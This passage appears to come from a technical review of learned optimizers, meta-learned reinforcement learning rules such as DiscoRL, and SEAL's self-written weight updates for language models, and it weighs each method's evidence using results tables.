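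Δθ = −0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

A learned optimizer applies the same small network to each of a model's weights separately, so an optimizer from an experiment on tiny models can also run on a large one. An outer loop called meta-training sets the network's own weights. It uses the current optimizer to train many small models, measures their losses, and adjusts the optimizer's weights to reduce those losses.

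Backpropagation could in principle compute those adjustments, but it works badly over long runs. The chain rule expresses the effect of an early update on the final loss as a product with one factor for each later step. A thousand factors of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, while a thousand factors of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004. In a real network the factors are matrices, and the final loss can be so sensitive to the optimizer's weights that even an exact derivative is of little use.

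Evolution strategies avoid the product because they estimate the slope of a smoothed version of the outer objective using only the losses that randomly altered copies of the optimizer achieve. They also don't require storing the history of the run. The simple version gives only one update per complete training run, while a newer version, persistent evolution strategies, gives one about every 50 steps. It keeps track of all the random changes made since the run began, so it can still account for the later effects of early changes.

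That removes the bias from cutting a run into pieces, but short-horizon bias remains if the runs are short. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) draws the length of each run at random between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so about half are shorter than 450 steps. It then uses the optimizer for runs of 50,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also point out that because every run normally begins with a freshly initialised model, much of the computation goes into early training, even after the optimizer handles that stage well.

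### VeLO

The largest attempt to solve these problems by scaling up was VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) meta-trained it at Google with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

In VeLO, a tiny network with four units in each hidden layer computes the update for each of the model's weights. A larger recurrent network, with one copy for each block of weights in the model, generates the tiny network's weights. Most of the computation is therefore done per block, and there are far fewer blocks than weights. The larger network also takes in the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so VeLO can produce its own learning rate schedule. The user has to supply only the total number of steps.

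A generator created the meta-training tasks by combining model types, datasets, loss functions and sizes. The tasks included training image models, language models and other learned optimizers, and the generator altered many of them further, for example by changing the numerical precision. Meta-training minimized the training loss at the end of each run. Metz and colleagues started with short runs on small models, then gradually increased the model size and the run length, which eventually reached 200,000 steps.

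VeLO's headline results came from 83 small tasks similar to those in its meta-training. The researchers tuned Adam's learning rate over 15 values, then measured how many steps Adam would need to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. A tougher comparison was with NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, which was given 1,000 tuning trials per task. A single run of VeLO beat it on more than 85% of the tasks.

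Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of them. But they also found that it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. It did worse than Adam at teaching a simulated robot to walk. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and performed worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though it used four times as much data per step.

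Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently checked the claims about VeLO on four MLCommons tasks: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images and predicting properties of molecules. They measured how long VeLO and five hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings, took to reach a target performance. An optimizer scores 1 if it is the fastest on every task and 0 if it misses every target.

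| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Two momentum methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

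VeLO did badly on training loss, the measure its meta-training had optimised. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached only the one for the molecules task, taking 13,215 seconds to Adam's 9,277. When both ran for the same number of steps, VeLO's training loss was higher than untuned Adam's on three of the four tasks.

VeLO was at a disadvantage in this comparison when its run was planned for the full budget. Its loss typically drops sharply just before the end of a planned run, but the targets came from performance at 75% of the budget, and the schedules for Adam and its relatives finished at about 75% of the allotted steps. The run planned for 75% of the time is therefore the fairer test, but VeLO still clearly lost on training speed there.

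VeLO did better on validation, which measures performance on examples not used in training. Within the time limit, it reached three of the four validation targets, while Adam reached one. On ImageNet, VeLO's accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 71.4% for the best default baseline. Rezk and colleagues suggest that on several of the tasks, fitting the training data less closely improves validation results, so VeLO gained from being slow. Even if so, someone who only wanted a good image classifier would still have preferred VeLO to those baselines. Nobody tuned the baselines for validation, so the result doesn't show that VeLO would beat tuned ones.

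The results also weakened the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. With its number of steps set for 75% of the full training time, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. Setting it for the full time reversed these results. The number of steps is therefore a setting that matters, although an ordinary learning rate schedule needs it too, and Adam also requires choosing a learning rate.

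### Using a learned optimizer to train itself

In an earlier paper, *Tasks, Stability, Architecture, and Compute* (2020), Metz and others meta-trained an optimizer on thousands of tasks and then used it to train a new learned optimizer from scratch. This showed that a learned optimizer could do a job normally done with Adam, even though that job was not among its original training tasks.

This falls well short of recursive self-improvement, which would require each new optimizer to be better at training optimizers than the one that trained it. The obvious control is a learned optimizer trained by tuned Adam with the same compute. Using learned optimizers to train new ones has not become the usual practice either. Six years later, Huang and colleagues meta-trained theirs with AdamW.

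### Lion, a rule instead of a network

Lion, the optimizer that came out of a search through 30,000 candidate formulas, first appeared in a 2023 paper called *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. For a gradient g and a running average m, the rule is

c = 0.9m + 0.1g
θ ← θ − η · (sign(c) + λθ)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where λ sets the weight decay. Apart from that decay, every weight moves by exactly η at each step, and the gradients determine only the direction. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two.

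All the learning behind Lion happened during the search, which produced a fixed formula that anyone can analyse, simplify or copy into a training program in a few lines. But Lion can't adjust itself to the task as VeLO can, so the user still has to choose the learning rate η and its schedule. Formula search may also be poorly suited to finding an optimizer as elaborate as VeLO, since Goldie and colleagues found in reinforcement learning that formulas scale badly to algorithms with a memory or many inputs.

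### Where learned optimizers stand in 2026

Learned optimizers now beat well-tuned AdamW in several tests on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They have not clearly beaten Muon, the best hand-designed rival. The strongest learned optimizers also once again use a learning rate that a person tunes.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and others released in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It orthogonalises the running average of that matrix's gradients, which means rescaling it so that all its independent directions have roughly equal strength. Directions that rarely show up in the gradients therefore get a larger share of each update than they would under Adam.

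Since VeLO, work on learned optimizers has mostly tried to reduce the compute needed for meta-training. μLO (2024) adopts a way of initialising and scaling networks that helps the same optimizer work on both narrow and wide models. Celo (2025) needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, but according to Moudgil and colleagues, it fails to carry over to large tasks because it also learns the schedule.

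Celo2 learns only the direction of each update, and the user sets the learning rate and its schedule. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. Celo2 orthogonalises the learned network's output as Muon does, and uses Adam's rule for some of the remaining weights. With a tuned learning rate, it reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights.

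Most of Celo2's strength on the model with 124 million weights may come from the parts that people designed. One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the learned part. A Celo2 variant and Muon used the same orthogonalisation and scaling and differed only in their input, which was the output of the learned network for the variant and a plain running average for Muon. The final loss was 3.3559 for the variant and 3.3564 for Muon, a difference too small to count as a win without repeated seeds. Default Celo2 finished at 3.368, slightly behind Muon.

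Huang and colleagues tried to improve the learned part with longer training runs. Their method saves a model when its loss is lowest, then starts most later runs from a saved model. This spends more of the computation on the late stages of training, where learned optimizers tend to fail. Early in meta-training, the method also makes the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one, which for Celo2 was Muon. The imitation gradually fades so that the learned rule can become better than the one it copied.

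The resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On the model with 1.3 billion, it beat AdamW but not Muon. The results on the two smaller models are weaker evidence because the researchers had also used those models to make design choices. They used the loss on the 30-million-weight model to choose which optimizer to imitate, and the loss on the 124-million-weight model to choose how often to restart from a saved model. Muon did better on the only model that hadn't guided the design, but that model's larger size could also explain the result, since Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones.

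On ImageNet, the new optimizer reached 76.4% accuracy with one type of model, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. With another type, it reached 76.1%, compared with 75.8% for AdamW. These are averages over three seeds, and the differences are larger than the spread between seeds. The comparison did not include Muon.

There is still little independent evidence. Eugene Belilovsky co-authored the papers on μLO, Celo, Celo2 and Huang and colleagues' method. MLCommons has since held a public competition using the benchmark that Rezk and colleagues used, now called AlgoPerf, and hand-designed methods won both tracks in 2024. Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon works on whole matrices, won the track that allowed tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the track that did not.

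Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, provide an outside test on 12 small tasks with three seeds each. Their own optimizer stores average gradients from separate stretches of the past, and a small network decides how much each stretch should contribute to the next update. It needed 0.87 GPU-hours of meta-training. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the improvements over Adam at its default settings were:

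| Optimizer | Tuned for each task? | Gain over default Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | No | +5.3% |
| VeLO | No | +4.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Yes | +3.7% |
| Adam | Yes | +2.9% |
| AdamW | Yes | +2.8% |
| μLO | No | +0.4% |
| Celo2 | No | −6.0% |

These results support part of the original claim for VeLO, since on small models it did better on average than tuned hand-designed optimizers. Celo2 probably scored poorly because it depends on a tuned learning rate, which it doesn't seem to have had in this comparison. Individual results also differed a lot from the averages. On the one vision task, Choi and colleagues' optimizer reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for tuned AdamW and 35.2% for VeLO.

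The optimizer also left some layers of the language models to Adam. On a larger language model with 110 million weights, this arrangement tied with Adam at a loss of 7.41. A model with only 4 million weights had reached a loss of 3.46 on the same kind of task, so probably neither optimizer trained the larger model properly, and the tie is weak evidence of how the method scales.

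## Can a machine discover a better reinforcement learning rule than people have?

A reinforcement learning rule does more than an optimizer, because it also determines, from a stream of actions and rewards, what the agent should learn. This gives an outer loop more room to improve on human designs but also makes the search harder.

Most human-designed rules rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. They usually learn it by bootstrapping, which moves one state's estimate toward a target equal to the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose a corridor ends in a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The last square gets a value of 1 on the first trip, the square before it gets 0.9 on the second, and the one before that gets 0.81 on the third. An actor-critic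 algorithm uses these estimates to judge actions, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

Early work kept an algorithm of this kind and tuned the numbers in it. Later work tried to learn the algorithm itself, including what the agent should predict.

### Tuning a few numbers during training

Xu and colleagues tested their meta-gradient method on 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each game's score so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player, then report the median across games. The baseline was IMPALA, an actor-critic system from DeepMind. The method could adapt the discount, λ (which controls how the agent bootstraps), or both. The table shows median scores after 200 million frames.

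| Settings tuned during training | With the default discount of 0.99 | With a hand-tuned discount of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 192% | 257% |
| λ | 186% | 247% |
| Discount | 281% | 276% |
| Discount and λ | 243% | 288% |

(In the last two rows, the discount at the top of the column is the fixed reference value in the outer objective.)

Adapting the discount added 89 points over the default baseline. But changing the discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 added 65 points, so a better-tuned baseline removes most of the advantage. The best self-tuning agent still beat the hand-tuned baseline by about 30 points. Its lead was larger in a second test, which started games from positions that human players had reached. There it scored 293%, compared with 212% for the hand-tuned baseline.

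Changing the discount during training changes what the value estimates mean, so Xu and colleagues gave the agent its current settings as an extra input. Without that input, the agent that adapted its discount scored 183% in the second test, lower than the agent with a fixed discount.

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to about 20 settings. These included the weight of each part of the loss and a correction for experience collected by an older version of the agent. The outer loss was the original hand-designed loss plus a penalty for changing the agent's behavior too much. Over three seeds per game, the median Atari score rose from 243%, for a baseline that already used the better discount, to 364%. Self-tuning accounts for only part of that rise, because the 364% agent also had extra outputs that helped it learn to interpret the screen,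 and these helped even when the settings were fixed.

Zahavy and colleagues found that scores generally rose as the agent tuned more settings, but one variant that also tuned a clipping threshold reached only 301%. Their agent scored lower than Xu and colleagues' agent when both tuned just the discount and λ, so details of the surrounding system can matter as much as the self-tuning. People still had to choose the numbers in the outer loss.

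### Learning a whole rule from toy tasks

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) replaced the whole rule with a neural network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). For each state, the agent outputs its action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers, y, with no assigned meaning. LPG determines how both should change.

LPG is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. It runs backwards through a stretch of the agent's experience, so later events can affect what the agent learns about earlier ones. At each step it takes in the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It outputs a target for y and a number that pushes the probability of that action up or down. It never receives the observation itself, so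 the same rule can train an agent in a grid or on a video game.

At first y has no effect on what the agent does. It becomes useful only once LPG has learned both to give it a meaning and to use it when adjusting the actions. Oh and colleagues found that training tended to be very unstable unless they penalized overconfident predictions, penalized large updates, and used a procedure to choose the agent's learning rate separately for each environment. On a new task, a person still had to choose the learning rate.

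The outer loop used 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect, plus chains in which the first action decides a reward at the end. LPG beat A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on most of them, even though the outer loop improved LPG with a hand-designed policy gradient method. A version of LPG that kept a conventional value function and learned only the policy update did much worse.

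The outer loop had largely reinvented the value function. A small network could recover the true state values from y almost as accurately as from conventional value estimates. It could also recover values for shorter time horizons, which a single conventional estimate does not contain.

LPG also worked on Atari games, although the outer loop had never used them. Agents exceeded human scores on 14 games and beat A2C on a few, but A2C was better overall. Performance on Atari improved as the number of toy environments grew, which suggested that a larger and harder set might produce a competitive rule.

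### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, tested that idea with many of the same researchers and complex games in place of toy tasks. Its agents have five outputs, where s is a state and a is an action:

| Output | Meaning | Source of its training target |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| y(s) | No preset meaning | Meta-network |
| z(s, a) | No preset meaning, but can differ for each action | Meta-network |
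| q(s, a) | Expected future reward after an action | Hand-designed formula |
| p(s, a) | The agent's action probabilities at the next step | Those probabilities once the agent gets there |

The form of y suits information about a whole situation, such as how promising it is, while z can describe the consequences of a particular action. The last two outputs are conventional, and including them focuses the search on finding something new for y and z.

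The meta-network is a neural network that computes the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ from the agent's outputs, actions and rewards over a stretch of experience. The agent then reduces the loss

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. L_aux trains q and p. The agent treats the targets as fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step towards them.

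As in LPG, one recurrent part of the meta-network processes the experience backwards. Another keeps a memory across updates throughout the agent's training, so the rule can behave differently early and late in training even though its weights stay the same.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that the meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random update rule. The outer loop improves it as follows:

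1. Start a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and train them all with the same meta-network.
2. After 20 updates, let the agents collect more experience, and use an actor-critic method to estimate how changes to their weights would affect their reward.
3. Use the chain rule to trace that effect back through the 20 updates to the weights of the meta-network.
4. Combine the results from all the agents, adjust the meta-network, and continue from where the agents left off.
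5. When an agent reaches the end of its allotted lifetime, replace it with a new agent that has random weights.

Because of the resets, the rule must work for new agents as well as experienced ones. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that DiscoRL's lifetimes ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps. Twenty updates cover only a tiny part of a lifetime, so the short-horizon bias of learned optimizers is also a risk here. An extra value function, used only during discovery, reduces the problem by estimating rewards beyond the 20 updates, but it can't capture how an early update affects learning much later.

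Differences between games also make the outer loop unstable. An agent in a game with large rewards could produce a much larger meta-gradient than the other agents and dominate the average. Gaspard's small-scale version of the procedure limits the size of each agent's meta-gradient and passes it through a separate copy of Adam before averaging. DiscoRL also normalizes its estimates of how good each action was and penalizes the meta-network for overconfident predictions and abrupt changes in policy.

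### What the discovered rules achieved

The first large rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games. DeepMind froze it and used it to train new agents on the same games. They reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, which is the average human-normalized score after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. In those units, 1 is human performance. This was higher than any published rule had achieved, including that of MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. (It is not comparable with the earlier medians of 288% and 364%, because the agents and the type of average differ.)

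The researchers then discovered a second rule, Disco103, by adding the 16 games of ProcGen, which generates new levels at random, and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, which take place in 3D worlds.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used for discovery; scored 13.86 | Used for discovery; similar score |
| ProcGen | Held out; beat published methods, including MuZero | Used for discovery; better than Disco57 |
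| Crafter, a survival game | Held out; competitive | Held out; about human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Held out; good enough for third place in a 2021 competition | Held out; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Held out; weaker than Disco103 | Held out; close to MuZero |

Disco57's ProcGen result is the best evidence that a machine found a better rule than people had. The outer loop had never used those games, and the comparison included strong human-designed methods. The NetHack ranking is harder to interpret because the entries differed in many ways besides their learning rules. The researchers therefore trained an IMPALA agent in the same set-up, and it did much worse than Disco57.

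The choice of discovery environments had a large effect on how well the rule performed. A rule discovered on grid-worlds like those used for LPG did much worse on Atari than Disco57 did, and Oh and colleagues found that performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments. People still chose those environments, so some of the human effort moved from designing the rule to designing its training set.

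In other experiments, the discovered rules were weaker when the agent lacked the free-form predictions y and z, or the conventional value prediction. The free-form predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when the agent would become less certain what to do. Disco57 also used predictions about later states to build targets for earlier ones, a form of bootstrapping that arose during discovery.

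### How strong is the evidence?

The Atari result does not show that Disco57 carries over to new tasks. The agents in the final test were new, but the outer loop had adjusted the rule to raise scores on the same games, using about 600 million steps per game. Atari has also shaped human-designed methods to some extent, because researchers have spent years testing ideas on it, but Disco57 was fitted to the whole benchmark much more directly.

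The held-out benchmarks are a better test, but most results came from only two seeds, and the researchers chose the agent's learning rate from three values on each held-out benchmark. If all three rates were equally good, the best of three single runs would look better than average by 0.85 times the seed noise, or 0.6 times if two seeds were averaged for each rate. This advantage is probably too small to explain a large lead across 16 ProcGen games, but it matters more for a close result on a single game such as Crafter. People also tune human-designed methods, so a fair comparison would give every method the same number of trials.

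DiscoRL would not be fully self-improving even with a strong result, because Disco103 only trains other agents and the discovery process used a hand-designed actor-critic method throughout.

### Outside tests of Disco103

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can test it without repeating the discovery, which used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Three outside studies from late 2026 give mixed results. All three used much smaller agents or simpler tasks than the original, so they test how widely the rule works but don't check its headline scores.

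Gaspard compared it with DQN, a human-designed algorithm that learns the expected future reward of each action. Each method trained five agents per game for 4 million steps. The agents were small networks, and in the four Atari games they received the console's memory instead of the screen. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across agents, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
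|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN did better on four of the six tasks. Disco103 did better on Qbert and Seaquest, although the Seaquest difference is well within the noise. On Breakout, Disco103 scored about the same as a rule with random weights. The original evaluation used large image-processing networks and much longer training, and Gaspard used a single learning rate for Disco103. These results therefore don't contradict the *Nature* paper, but they show that Disco103 is not a safe default for small problems.

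Gaspard also ran the discovery procedure itself on a small scale, using 16 training games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. After 616 GPU-hours, the resulting rule beat its random starting point on all 26 games tested, including the six in the table. This is independent evidence that the outer loop can improve a rule, though from a single discovery run. DQN still scored higher on all six human-designed games. The new rule was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

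*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested Disco103 on a wider range of small tasks. In an endless game of catching a ball with a paddle, Disco103 scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for DQN. On another continuing task, tracking a target, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. In an exploration test, Disco103, DQN and A2C could usually find and keep a reward 12 steps deep, but none did so reliably at greater depths.

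One of Luo's experiments shows how easily a comparison can credit the wrong component. The agents learned to catch a ball, and then Luo reversed the controls. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, but its advantage came from discarding old data sooner. DQN was learning from a store of 100,000 past steps, many of them from before the reversal and now misleading. When Luo reduced the store to 28,672 steps, the same size as Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103. It did better still when Luo emptied its store at the reversal.

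Luo also found a benefit from the memory that Disco103 carries between updates. In the simple catching game, the rule kept working when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule worked only for factors from 1 to 1,000. Handling a wide range of reward sizes is useful for a rule meant to work on many games without adjustment.

Luo's worst result was on the full Atari version of Pong, where all 30 runs stayed close to the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network was outputting only zeros, so almost no information from the screen was getting through. This points to a problem with the set-up, which Luo recommends fixing before drawing conclusions about the rule. It also shows that using Disco103 successfully can depend on details that the released weights don't specify.

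Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the rule, Disco103, to train agents that work in teams while their partners are also learning, which its designers had not trained it to do. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, MAPPO led after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 led slightly after a million.

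### Searching for rules with language models

DiscoRL's rule is a large neural network that people can't read as a formula. Rules that a language model writes as code are easier to inspect.

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding rules for parts of reinforcement learning, including the optimizer, the whole policy update (using LPG), and the penalty that PPO, a popular actor-critic method, uses to discourage large policy changes. Besides evolution, meta-gradients and language models, they tried distillation, which trains a new network or formula to imitate a rule the outer loop already found. Copying a learned rule into another network sometimes improved the rule without further experience in the environment. This may be because a smaller copy can't reproduce all the quirks the original picked up from its training tasks.

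No method in the comparison was best for everything. Formulas handle memory and large numbers of inputs badly. DiscoRL's meta-network has both, which helps explain why DiscoRL uses a neural network. The comparison did not include DiscoRL, so it can't show whether a language model could match DiscoRL's rule with the same compute.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) looked for unfamiliar rules by banning actor-critic methods and bootstrapped value estimates. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus, both since replaced by newer models, rewrote one component of a rule at a time or combined two rules into one. Each candidate rule trained agents on five tasks, with five seeds per task. The search ran for ten generations, each taking about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs.

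The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The table compares the better of these two with the best of four established algorithms: PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | Used in the search? | Best established algorithm | Better evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 | 261 |
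| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 |
| Reacher | No | −2.05 | −2.67 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −27.2 |

The evolved rules scored higher than the established algorithms on three tasks, tied on two and scored lower on five. Swimmer is the only clear win, since the leads on LunarLander and MountainCar are small compared with the variation between seeds. The scores are based on the best version of each agent saved during training, so they don't reflect that many agents got worse again before the end. The evolved rules also got an extra round of tuning on the test tasks, which the established algorithms apparently did not get.

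Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that the rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new kinds of update. They also added a learned value estimate, one of the banned ideas, to the better-performing planner. This lowered its best scores on all three tasks they report but made results more consistent across seeds. A search that judges each run only by its best score would probably reject that change, though someone who needed a dependable algorithm might prefer it.

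A search that starts from established algorithms doesn't have to rediscover what already works. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models modify programs based on PPO, DQN and SAC. They can change how a program processes observations, sets its learning targets, defines its loss and shapes its rewards. Evaluating candidates in stages cut the compute to about 87 GPU-hours, roughly a fifteenth of the estimated amount needed to test every candidate in full. But judging candidates at an early stage can bring back short-horizon bias.

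## Can a language model learn to write its own weight updates?

A language model can specify its own next weight update by writing a "self-edit", and reinforcement learning can teach it to write more useful ones. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SEAL, in which the model that writes the self-edits is also the model they update.

### How SEAL works

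Each round of the outer loop goes like this:

1. The model reads a context, such as a passage of text or a few solved puzzles.
2. It writes several candidate self-edits.
3. For each self-edit, the training code fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on it.
4. Each copy takes a test related to the context. If the context was a passage, the copy has to answer questions without seeing it.
5. A self-edit earns a reward r of 1 if its copy did better than the model did before the update, and 0 otherwise.
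6. The original model trains on the self-edits that earned a 1, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. The copies are thrown away.

With N contexts and M self-edits for each, step 6 moves the weights in the direction

(1/NM) Σ r · ∇ log p(self-edit | context)

where p is the probability that the model gives to writing that self-edit. Self-edits with r = 0 drop out of the sum, so the update amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones. The formula treats r as a fixed number, but in fact it depends on the current weights. A self-edit that helped an older version of the model may not help the current one, so every round needs new ones. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

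When the context is a passage, the self-edit is a list of its implications. If a passage mentions that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, one line might be "Work on the bridge began in 1924." When the context is a set of puzzles, the self-edit specifies how to train. The field names below come from the paper, and the values are an illustration:

```
{
  "data_generation": {
    "use_basic_augmentations": true,
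    "use_size_augmentations": false,
    "use_chain_augmentations": true,
    "use_repeat_augmentations": false
  },
  "training": {
    "strategy": "train_using_output_tokens",
    "learning_rate": 0.0001,
    "num_train_epochs": 2
  }
}
```

The first four lines set how extra practice puzzles are made, for example by rotating, flipping or resizing the originals. The last three set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which parts of the text count towards the loss.

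### Recalling facts from a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages. The model wrote five self-edits per passage, and the researchers tested each with three training seeds and kept only the best. Each passage had only a handful of questions, so some of the selected edits presumably scored best by chance. That makes the learning less efficient, but it doesn't inflate the final result, which was measured on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

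The table shows the percentage of questions the model answers correctly without the passage in its prompt. In the first column, the model trains on one passage at a time and returns to the same starting weights before the next. In the second, it trains on all 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
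| Passage and implications from the model before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between SEAL and training on the passage alone. Nearly half of it (6.2 points) comes from adding implications that the model writes, even without the outer loop. The outer loop adds the other 7.3 points, but only 2.8 points with 200 passages.

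SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, by 0.7 points on single passages. That is about seven questions out of 974, so the two are effectively tied. The lead grows to 4.4 points on 200 passages, but the untrained Qwen model was already ahead of GPT-4.1 there.

All these results used a prompt that asked for a list of implications. An appendix tries four other prompts:

| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
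|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

The untrained model scores 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage, which is higher than SEAL's headline result and requires no outer loop. The comparison with GPT-4.1 therefore depends heavily on the prompt, because GPT-4.1 was also asked to write implications and might have scored higher with a better prompt.

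The same table is also the best evidence that the outer loop works, because the trained model beat the untrained one with all five prompts. After two rounds, the gains range from 2.5 to 11.4 points. The smallest is for the long list, where the untrained score was already among the highest, and the paper's stated range of roughly 6 to 11 points overlooks it. Training also tends to make the self-edits longer and more detailed, so part of what the model learned is probably something a person could have asked for in the prompt. But training still added 6.2 points with the rewriting prompt, so a good prompt doesn't replace the training entirely.

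Two rounds are too few to show that the gains continue. With three of the five prompts, the second round added less than a point or made the result slightly worse. Zweiger and colleagues also report diminishing returns from further rounds on the original prompt.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has about a billion weights and can't solve most of these puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues therefore picked 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles that it could solve after fine-tuning with the best settings people had found.

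The model wrote 15 self-edits for each training puzzle and learned from the successful ones in a single round. It then wrote five for each test puzzle, giving 40 attempts in total.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5% |
| Best human-designed settings | 100% |

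The improvement from 8 successes to 29 in 40 attempts is large, and the test puzzles played no part in the training. But the five attempts at each puzzle are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to eight, the number of puzzles, than to 40. Human-designed settings scored 100% because of how the researchers chose the puzzles, and none of these percentages indicates how the model would do on ARC as a whole.

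One fixed configuration was enough to solve every test puzzle, so the model only had to find such a configuration and keep writing it, without adapting its settings to each puzzle. The obvious equal-budget baseline would use the best configuration from the 165 training trials on every test puzzle. The experiment did not include this baseline, so it shows that a model can learn to choose training settings but not that this is better than an ordinary search.

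### Forgetting after repeated updates

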